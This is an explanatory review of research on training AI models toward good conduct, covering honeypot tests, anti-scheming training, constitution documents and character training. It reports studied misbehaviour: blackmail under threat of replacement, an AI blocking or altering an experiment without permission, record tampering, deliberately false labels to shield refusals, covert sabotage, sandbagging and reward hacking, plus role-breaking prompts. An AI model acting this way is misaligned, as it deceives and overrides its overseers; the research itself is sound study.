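Kutasov and colleagues argue that data unlike the test is more likely to improve conduct in general. Their main evidence is an automated alignment assessment, in which one model probes another for many kinds of bad conduct. Training on the honeypot data did not improve results on it, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. They used an older version of the assessment, but it covers much more than the three tests.

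However, the advice data was less independent of the test than its form suggests. It never put the model in the tested situation, but it was aimed at the failure from the start. According to the appendix, the pipeline began by giving a model the constitution and a summary of the unwanted behaviour, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The model then listed principles that seemed relevant, and the scenarios were based on those principles. The instruction in step 5 also included the part of the constitution about safety.

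The researchers also tracked the honeypot results while trying many variants of their datasets. Choosing the variant that scores best on a test favours data that suits that test, even if none of the examples resemble it. The broader assessment is therefore more convincing than the honeypot score, provided the researchers didn't use it to choose among variants.

It is also difficult to separate the effect of distance from that of quality. The misalignment rates line up as follows:

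| Training situations | Weaker responses | Better responses |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots like the test | 15% (30M tokens) | 3% (30M), 1% (85M) |
| Difficult advice | 19% (without the final rewrite) | 1% (3M) |

Response quality made a large difference in both rows, but we can't isolate any effect of distance. With weaker responses, the honeypot data did slightly better than the advice data, probably in part because it had about ten times as many tokens. With better responses, the advice data needed far fewer tokens, but only its responses had been carefully rewritten. The weaker responses in the two rows also aren't directly comparable, because only the advice responses had the benefit of a temporary instruction.

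The missing experiment would rewrite the honeypot responses against the constitution in the same way, train on the same number of tokens from each dataset, and compare the models on the broader assessment. If the honeypot model still did worse there, the distance between the training situations and the evaluation would be a good explanation. For now, there is strong evidence that better responses help and suggestive evidence that more distant situations do.

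### How the released models behave in new scenarios

Anthropic used the honeypot data for only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the original three tests, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 attempts. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from the honeypot data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

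*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an outside benchmark, found a similar difference. Its 35 scenarios pair each of five kinds of threat with each of seven industries. In each scenario, the agent gets a few routine office tasks and, while doing them, discovers the threat and an opportunity to misbehave. Each model ran through every scenario 25 times. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of the 875 attempts (about 61), and Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2% (about two).

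We would expect the gap between 2 in 52,000 and 61 in 875 if Sonnet 4.5 had learned to handle the original tests better than temptation in general. The gap could also exist because *AM-Bench* counts more kinds of misconduct, such as gaming a performance measure, and uses a model to do the scoring. *AM-Bench* doesn't include Sonnet 4, so we can't tell how much Sonnet 4.5 had improved on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's rate of 7.0% is low compared with 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.2% without Anthropic's training.

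The system card also reports that Sonnet 4.5 improved on every measure of harmful autonomous action in Anthropic's automated audits. The released model differed from its predecessors in many other ways, so this improvement is compatible with the finding that honeypot training didn't help with audits. For the same reason, we can't credit the difficult-advice data with the better conduct of Sonnet 4.6. The near-perfect honeypot scores are also hard to interpret because the models often recognised the tests. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding full results for Haiku 4.5 on a later version of the suite.

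Later Claude models still misbehave when researchers look for new kinds of failure. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a fictional AI laboratory whose next experiment raised concerns about model welfare. None of the five Claude models secretly sabotaged the experiment in 100 runs, but Opus 4.6 blocked or changed it without permission in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team it had done so. In another scenario, where a company founder hides a payment to himself, Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in none.

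The researchers found that a model can reason about ethics and then give a false answer. They showed Claude models transcripts in which another Claude had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed the order. The right answer was always no. When told that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to discourage such behaviour in future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When told this about transcripts labelled compliant instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3% of cases.

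Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models were likely to care about, so these figures don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Nothing links the behaviour specifically to the difficult-advice data. But it does show a limitation of training a model to reason about ethics. Good reasons for refusing to cheat can also lead a model to lie for a good cause, unless it treats honesty as a constraint on how it pursues that cause.

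### Anti-scheming training at OpenAI

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried a related approach to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses covert actions as a stand-in for scheming and defines them as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

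The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. This specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception. It requires the model to treat an action as forbidden when in doubt, to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. It also rules out excuses such as serving a greater good. It is more like a short list of rules than Claude's constitution is, but the model still has to work out how the rules apply.

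Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) explains that the training environments covered only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking rules. The 26 held-out evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, went much further. They included sabotage, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), in settings from software engineering to game theory. Different researchers had built them independently. Training greatly reduced covert actions in both of the OpenAI models:

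| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is much broader transfer than the puzzle experiments would suggest, and it came from a narrow set of situations. The specification probably helped. The test situations were new to the models, but they had already been trained on its first rule, which covers every kind of covert action in the tests. The training may also have strengthened conduct that the models mostly had already. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains that the researchers added it to production versions of o3 and o4-mini, which had already been through a lot of alignment training.

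The effect was weaker in conversations resembling ordinary use. On OpenAI's internal test for deception in chat, which includes cases where a model falsely says it has completed a task, the rate of deception fell by about 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%. On the held-out evaluations, the reduction was about 97%. OpenAI warns that the two results come from different methods and can't be compared directly, and it doesn't fully understand why the chat result was weaker. One possible cause is that the trained models more often recognised the evaluations as tests, which also reduces covert actions.

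A few serious failures remained. The models sometimes acted covertly, either without considering the specification or despite having considered it. In very rare cases, they invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

Apollo Research also tested whether anti-scheming training could overcome a bad goal that a model already had. The researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor. This made covert actions more common even in situations unrelated to the successor, which resembles the spread of misconduct in emergent misalignment. Anti-scheming training then suppressed most of this behaviour, but further probing still found cases in which the model broke the principles to pursue its hidden goal. The experiment didn't include a model that tries to resist the training, which would be harder to correct.

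Further training on skills such as coding raised the rate for o4-mini from 0.3% to 0.8%, undoing about 6% of the improvement. The researchers noticed that the model had started to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules.

### Predictions 1 and 2

The first prediction was that data resembling a test would improve results on that test far more than conduct elsewhere. This held for the honeypot data with better responses, which nearly eliminated misconduct on the three tests but didn't improve results on the broader audit. It failed for the plain refusals, which hardly helped even on the tests they resembled. The anti-scheming results also fit the prediction poorly, because narrow training improved conduct on many kinds of evaluation, though the smaller improvement in chat suggests this transfer may have limits. Resemblance to the test therefore seems to matter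 less for conduct than for puzzles when the training also teaches a general standard.

The evidence better supports the second prediction, that data forcing the right reasoning could beat data closer to the test. Training on conversations in which the model only gives advice worked as well as training on a much larger set of near-copies of the test. Similarly, one-answer tasks improved Pang and Wang's model on problems that its other training data resembled more closely. In both studies, the two models did about equally well on the usual test, which was familiar problems for Pang and Wang's models and the honeypots for the Claude models. Only a test further from the training data could separate them.

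But the reasoning came from a different source in each study. Guessing failed on tasks with one correct answer, so RL favoured derivation without anyone demonstrating it. The ethical dilemmas didn't force good reasoning. Training on the same kind of dilemma with unrevised responses still left the misalignment rate at 19%. The model learned from reasoning that Claude had written into the responses, much as a puzzle-trained model learned to check its work by imitating a stronger model. The model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how well the writer of those responses understood the standard, and on whether the developer can recognise a response that only sounds principled.

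## Do documents and stories about a constitution change conduct?

Training on documents and stories about a well-behaved AI can change how a model acts, even though they aren't conversations with a user. At Anthropic, training on such texts cut a model's blackmail rate by more than two thirds. OpenAI trained another model on a similar amount of text and found no consistent benefit on realistic tests. The training that followed probably explains much of the difference, but nobody has tested this directly on either company's models.

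### How a developer makes the corpus

A corpus of hundreds of millions of tokens can easily become repetitive. Kutasov and colleagues get variety by branching, and Claude does the writing at every step:

1. List about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Split each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This gives several thousand subtypes.
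3. Draft several documents for each subtype, with the whole constitution in the prompt.
4. Give each draft to a new instance of Claude, which compares it with the constitution, lists its faults and rewrites it.
5. Score the documents for consistency with the constitution and discard the weak ones.

The instructions forbid dates, links, named experts and invented facts about the world, because the model would learn those too. They also forbid common names such as Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition. Some documents are neutral about the constitution or critical of it. But any quotation from Claude has to fit the constitution, because otherwise the model could learn that it behaves differently.

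The team also tried more direct texts, such as claims that an AI that follows one part of the constitution also follows the rest. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

Small faults in the corpus may determine whether the method works. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes many weeks of failed attempts with Gemini 3 Flash, in which the model often lost general ability. In many of the early documents, a character criticised Gemini and then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. Other documents forced a trait into situations where it didn't belong, because the team had generated them from a short list of traits. The list that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not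 to follow them. The team changed many things without testing each one separately, so we don't know which changes mattered.

### Why documents might teach differently from dialogues

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by converting their documents into chats. For each document, Claude wrote a user question that the document could answer, and the assistant's reply was a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

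Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and learns from chats how to use that knowledge. A chat in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact could teach the model that fact, but it could also teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject.

Stories may have another advantage, because a narrator can describe what a character thinks while making a decision. Replies to users rarely include this.

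Documents may also change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. Kutasov and colleagues think their models treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the Claude character more than the model's idea of AIs in general.

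There is also evidence that training on documents can fail to change conduct. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the models' opinions on directly related questions, but not their behaviour on later tasks. Training on political conversations did change behaviour on a later task. The synthetic documents were about the world rather than about how an AI behaves, which may be why they didn't change the models' behaviour.

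### Stories, blackmail and later RL

Anthropic's first experiment with stories used only 14 million tokens of fiction about superintelligent AIs that behave as the constitution describes. The team trained a base model on these stories and then on ordinary chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypot tests than a model trained only on the chats, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

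The team later wrote roughly 12,000 stories whose characters show good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, many of them ordinary conversations with users. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct in the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

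Training on a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large corpus with more emphasis on stories gave the best result, cutting the rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so more documents would probably have lowered it further. The difficult-advice conversations brought a different model's misconduct down to about 1% with only 3 million tokens. That model started from a much lower rate, but demonstrations in chat do seem to need far less text than documents do.

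To test whether the effect lasts, the team prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT. The team trained the other three on constitution documents first, then gave one ordinary SFT, one SFT on harmless conduct, and one SFT on questions about the model's values. They then trained all four with RL in environments that target harmlessness. The benefit of the documents lasted through this RL, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

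This RL rewarded much the same conduct that the documents described, so it was a fairly easy test of persistence. RL that rewards different conduct could have a different effect. For example, Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if the RL environments encouraged it.

### Reciting the constitution and acting on it

Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it, but Kutasov and colleagues take this correlation as evidence that the models had partly internalised what they had learned.

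The correlation doesn't show that better recall caused better conduct. The models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both separately. Later RL also improved recall of the constitution without improving scores on the open-ended questions. Similarly, Google DeepMind's first document-trained Gemini models were better at listing the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

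Anthropic's models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference remained after SFT on conversations that fit the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully identify with the Claude character.

One possible cause is the documents' point of view. The rewriting instructions require them to describe Claude as an outsider would, except in quotations and sample conversations. A model could learn a lot about Claude from such texts, as it does about a public figure, without learning that it is Claude.

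### The same examples, different values

The clearest demonstration that documents can change the effect of later training uses the cheese preferences mentioned earlier, which could reflect a taste for either affordable or American things. Li and colleagues wrote a model spec for each explanation. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, a stage they call model spec midtraining, and then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

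The first copy of the model then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. The model seems to have learned from the documents which value the examples reflected, and the examples then led it to express that value.

In the Bayesian account of personas, two explanations fit the examples equally well, and the documents made one of them more likely before the model saw any examples.

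Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, the test in which an email agent discovers that the company may replace it. Their spec for this test explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The table shows how often two models took harmful actions.

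| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The second row is the deliberative-alignment baseline, which copies only the SFT stage of that method and omits the RL. The comparison therefore doesn't show that documents would beat the full method. For Qwen3-32B, the baseline alone achieved most of the improvement. The spec also covered the motives that the test provokes, so only the test's format was new.

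The documents helped less as the number of conversations grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents helped at every size, and models that had them needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to do equally well. But with the most conversations, and with reasoning written out, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Li and colleagues accept that the documents might add little for a developer who does a lot of reasoning training afterwards.

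### Rules, reasons and subrules

A developer also has to decide what the constitution should contain. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed subrules instead. The second and third were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Reasons did better at preventing one particular failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act:

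| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This supports the view of Askell and colleagues that a model that understands a rule will apply it better in unforeseen situations. Detailed rules also helped, and a developer can include both.

### OpenAI's test of the Tice data

OpenAI's experiment used documents from an earlier study. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to find out whether text about AIs affects a model's own behavior. They tested the models by asking what an AI would do in a given situation, with one good option and one bad one. For each of 2,671 questions, other models wrote thousands of articles, stories and other documents about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of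 the training data.

Training on documents in which the AI chose well cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On 1,503 further questions, which had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The transfer ratio is about 0.94, far above most of the ratios for puzzles. But both sets use the same two-option format and similar subjects, so the second set is only slightly out-of-distribution. The original model's rates were also not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

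The benefit lasted through ordinary post-training, which did not include RL. In the most favourable setting, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the original model. Surprisingly, a model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the original, choosing badly 21% of the time. When such documents came only near the end of training, the model did worse than the original.

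OpenAI repeated the document stage on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (around 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs. A second trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

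On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, models trained on documents about good behavior did best and those trained on documents about bad behavior did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The choice of training documents made little difference on five of the seven chat tests. On the other two, the model trained on documents showing good behavior did better on a blackmail test, while the one trained on documents showing bad behavior did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both models matched or beat the third model on every chat test. On tests with tools, the three models' averages did not differ significantly, but their rankings varied by test. For example, the model trained on good examples did best on a test about falsifying logs and worst on one about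 verifying a long document.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model, which might help it learn good behaviour from later RL. The documents might also make the model better at recognising tests. OpenAI tested neither explanation. Any earnest text about doing things properly might have the same effect. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a control that could test this, a made-up handbook of careful work that resembles Claude's constitution in structure and tone but contains no ethics and never mentions AI.

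### Differences between the experiments

The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | Scenarios in which various AIs behave well or badly |
| Amount | Up to about 350M tokens | About 340M tokens |
| Later SFT | Ordinary chats, some about harmlessness | Reasoning tasks, no safety training |
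| Later RL | Rewards for harmless conduct | Rewards for correct answers |
| Model | Small and medium Claude models | Similar to o4-mini |
| Main tests | Honeypots, questions about values, automated audit | Multiple choice, chat, tasks with tools |

The amount of text was nearly the same, so it can't explain the disagreement on its own. The results also conflict less than they seem. Both companies used a version of the blackmail scenario, and good documents reduced blackmail in both. OpenAI's result was negative mainly because this improvement did not extend to most of its other tests.

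### Training after the documents

Later training is the best-supported explanation for the difference. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, documents alone and conversations alone each had much less effect than the two together. A model may need examples that connect what it has learned about a good AI with its own role as the assistant.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, studied this connection in models with up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant responds to the preceding text in the first person and cites relevant articles of a constitution. All the models then went through SFT on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same style.

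On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the comments helped when the later SFT matched their style, but lost most of their benefit when the model instead trained on ordinary answers to the same prompts. Raising the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% made models harder to trick into harmful answers but hardly changed their choices in the dilemmas.

Another experiment left out every SFT example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model trained with comments still cited those articles 21% as often as usual, while a model trained without comments never did. So the assistant could use something it had learned only in pretraining.

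OpenAI's later training contained no safety examples and nothing designed to connect the assistant with the AIs in the documents. This could explain why so little of the effect appeared in the chat and tool tests. Many of the Anthropic models also had only ordinary chats after the documents, but those chats came from Claude's own training data and may have portrayed the intended character. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to add conversations in which the assistant behaves like the AIs in the documents.

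Later training can also remove what a model learned from the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports training Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. The comparison model was trained on a similar number of questions and answers with the same message. Both models were then trained on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals. The table shows their scores on 26 questions about animal welfare.

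| Ordinary conversations added | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents provided 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the document model's large advantage at the start is not a fair comparison of the two formats. After 5,000 conversations, the difference between the models was no longer significant. This was partly because the question-and-answer model's score had risen, but the document model had also lost about a third of its original score.

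The effect on compassion towards people lasted longer. The documents never mentioned people, but the model trained on them was more compassionate towards people than the one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference was still significant after ordinary SFT. This suggests the model learned something broader than a rule about animals, although the test of human compassion had only 15 questions.

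The paper suggests that the effect faded because the model had already learned to be an assistant before it saw the documents. Tice and colleagues started from a model without post-training and found a lasting effect. Google DeepMind also had more success starting from a pretrained model. But neither comparison isolates the effect of training order.

### Contradictory examples

A few contradictory examples can do more damage than thousands of unrelated ones. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes in an imaginary world. A model can follow a Charter of seven fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. In one of their largest experiments, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter.

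They then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time, as we would expect from the cheese experiment. But when 164 of the examples (2%) showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the Charter, the rate fell to 13%. Contrary examples had a weaker effect in the opposite experiment, where a model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time without them and 46% of the time with the same number of them.

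We would expect this if documents mainly affect how a model interprets ambiguous examples, since they would then have less effect once the examples are clear. This is a serious problem for developers, because a large training set could easily contain a few per cent of examples in which the assistant puts success ahead of its principles.

The Charter was also invented, so the experiment says more about new rules than about virtues such as honesty, which pretraining already supports.

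### What the documents contain

No published experiment has compared Anthropic's documents with those of Tice and colleagues using the same model, subsequent training and tests. Researchers have tested some of the differences in content separately, with mixed results.

Results conflict most clearly for stories. Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain fiction to include kind AIs, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a steadfast AI companion. These stories did much worse than the scenario documents. One likely reason is that the scenario documents closely matched the test questions. Another is that most of a long story is plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories worked better. This may be because they contain more narration about how the AI makes its decisions, but Anthropic's models were also more capable.

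Documents that show conduct seem to work better than documents that describe it. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about all seven Charter rules but then gave them examples of only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the Charter. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank in both models when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers following these two rules with an equal amount of description.

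This can't explain OpenAI's weak results, since its documents showed AIs making choices in detail. A more plausible explanation is that the documents didn't clearly identify those AIs as the model being trained. In the animal study, models became more compassionate when the documents said that AI assistants care about animals than when the documents said only that animal welfare matters. In the study by Minder and colleagues, third-person comments were little better than no comments on questions about the constitution, though this comparison used only the smaller models.

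### The type of RL

OpenAI rewarded correct answers, while Anthropic rewarded harmless conduct. Baines and colleagues ran the closest test of this difference, training a Gemma 4 model on the ambiguous shipping tasks with either SFT or RL. After SFT, Charter documents raised how often the model followed the Charter by 34 percentage points. After RL without written-out reasoning, the documents raised it by only 8 points, and models mostly chose profit with or without them.

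When the model did write out its reasoning, it often used the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Choosing the cheapest crew was always correct in training, so RL did not discourage this.

This shows that RL can weaken the influence of documents even when it doesn't reward anything contrary to them. But the RL was on the same task as the test, not on mathematics or code, and the experiment didn't reward harmless conduct. Nobody has compared both companies' kinds of RL on models trained on the same documents. Developers can also combine the two kinds of RL. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with constitution documents and SFT, followed by RL that mixes mathematics and coding problems with questions whose answers another model scores against the constitution.

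### The model and the timing

Baines and colleagues tested models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, and a few contradictory examples weakened the documents' effect at every size. So larger models are not necessarily better at retaining what documents teach.

The benefit may grow with scale if the training starts early enough. Minder and colleagues compared including comments throughout pretraining with including the same comments only at the end. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 500 billion. The table shows the advantage of starting early, in percentage points.

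| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

In the larger model, adding the comments only at the end did not improve its choices in the dilemmas, but it made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, at least as much as starting early did. After further training on chemistry, every model got worse, but the early models kept their lead in the dilemmas. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry examples largely prevented the decline.

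These are still very small models, and none of them went through RL. The researchers measured which option the model assigned a higher probability, rather than what it did as an agent. Tice and colleagues also found less reason to start early. After post-training, their model trained on the documents throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that saw them only in the last 1% of training.

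Timing is unlikely to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results, because both companies added their documents after pretraining. The choice of model might explain it, but nobody has tested this. OpenAI's models scored much higher on the multiple-choice questions than Tice and colleagues' models did, so the documents had less room to improve their scores.

### The tests

Anthropic's largest reported improvement was on a test where the model initially misbehaved 65% of the time. OpenAI used a wider range of tests, including conversations based on real ChatGPT use and coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. A document about an AI that refuses to deceive its developers may be relevant to blackmail but offer little guidance on an impossible coding task. Running both companies' tests on both sets of models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference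 in tests, but no one has published such a comparison.

Chat tests can also miss a large change in behaviour. Baines and colleagues questioned their Charter-trained model before and after replacing 2% of the shipping examples. Both versions answered questions about the rules correctly and said about equally often that they preferred following them to making a profit. But when assigning ships, the original version usually followed the Charter, while the version trained with the replacements rarely did.

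## What do reports on character training show?

Character training aims to give an assistant stable traits, usually by training it on answers that show them. Most published tests measure how the trained models talk. The few that measure what the models do with tools have much less encouraging results.

### Anthropic's method

Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that staff began with a list of traits in Claude's own voice, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then produced the data:

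1. It wrote messages that a user might send and that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
2. With the list of traits in view, it wrote several answers to each message.
3. It ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits.

Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model to predict which answers fit best, then used that model to train Claude. No person wrote or rated the answers, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour. They kept the traits broad and did not want Claude to treat them as strict rules. They also didn't want Claude to echo each user's views, which they considered insincere, or to claim to have no views, which would be misleading.

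When Anthropic announced its new constitution in January 2026, it said its approach had changed significantly since 2023, though Claude still ranks possible answers to help make the training data.

Neither account includes a test, gives the amount of data, or compares Claude with a version trained without character training. The closest thing to a result is that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, which Anthropic thought might be partly due to character training. Anthropic also pointed out that being engaging is not the same as having a good character. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but this describes how Anthropic uses the constitution and is not a measurement. Anthropic's later experiments with constitution documents did measure conduct, but they tested a different method.

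### From a statement to a training example

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first version of character training that outsiders can inspect. They trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt 11 personas, using a separate copy of each model for each persona. Most personas are mainly ways of talking, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one cares about all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that sounds helpful. Each persona's constitution has about ten first-person statements.

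One statement describes the nonchalant persona as comfortably shrugging off minor errors. The researchers wrote five user messages for each statement, and a larger model added 45 more. In one message for this persona, a user has sent their boss an embarrassing typo and asks what to do.

A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers each message with the constitution in its prompt, and the small model answers without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the small model more likely to answer like the stronger one and less likely to give its usual answer.

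In the next stage, the small model trains on text it has written about its new character. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, for example by writing a biography or a diary entry. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama writes that its name is short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and lists eight principles, including always staying chill. The model also has 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then train the model on all 12,000 transcripts with SFT.

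For example, when a user asks whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog, the original Llama gives six numbered suggestions, including checking noise rules, contacting animal control and keeping a record. The nonchalant Llama suggests a chat through the fence, or just enjoying the dog as a free alarm system. Both discourage calling the police, but changing the manner of the answer also made it less useful, because the nonchalant version leaves out most of the practical options.

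### Testing the new character

Maiya and colleagues inferred the models' preferences from their answers rather than from what the models said about themselves. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 responses, or about 350 comparisons per trait, the researchers gave each of 144 traits an Elo score, which chess uses to rate players from their wins and losses.

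Both the flourishing and loving constitutions made the models less likely to choose traits like arrogance. The flourishing persona became more focused on ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving one became gentler. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

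The same constitution gave three different models very similar preferences. But all three had learned from the answers of GLM 4.5 Air, which then also judged the three models. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges can introduce bias and circularity. A trained model also gives up nothing by choosing to sound supportive instead of arrogant.

The researchers then tried to break the role by adding instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They checked whether a classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas could still identify them in the answers. Character training held up better than a system prompt, with which the model often went back to being the usual helpful assistant. It also did better on average than activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it answers. Steering was fairly reliable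 for Llama and Gemma but poor for Qwen.

In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) for recognising the intended persona in the second answer.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

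The self-written transcripts clearly made the personas more stable. They also more than doubled the amount of training text, from about 6 million tokens to 14 million, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from their content.

More resistance is not always better, because some of the added instructions are reasonable requests, such as to answer in a neutral tone. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic after such a request does well on this test even though it ignored the user's request.

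GLM 4.5 Air also judged which answers were more coherent. It chose the character-trained model's answers over the prompted model's in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen. For Gemma it did so in only 56.5%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so there was no clear difference. It chose character-trained answers over steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. Steered answers were sometimes so exaggerated that they stopped making sense.

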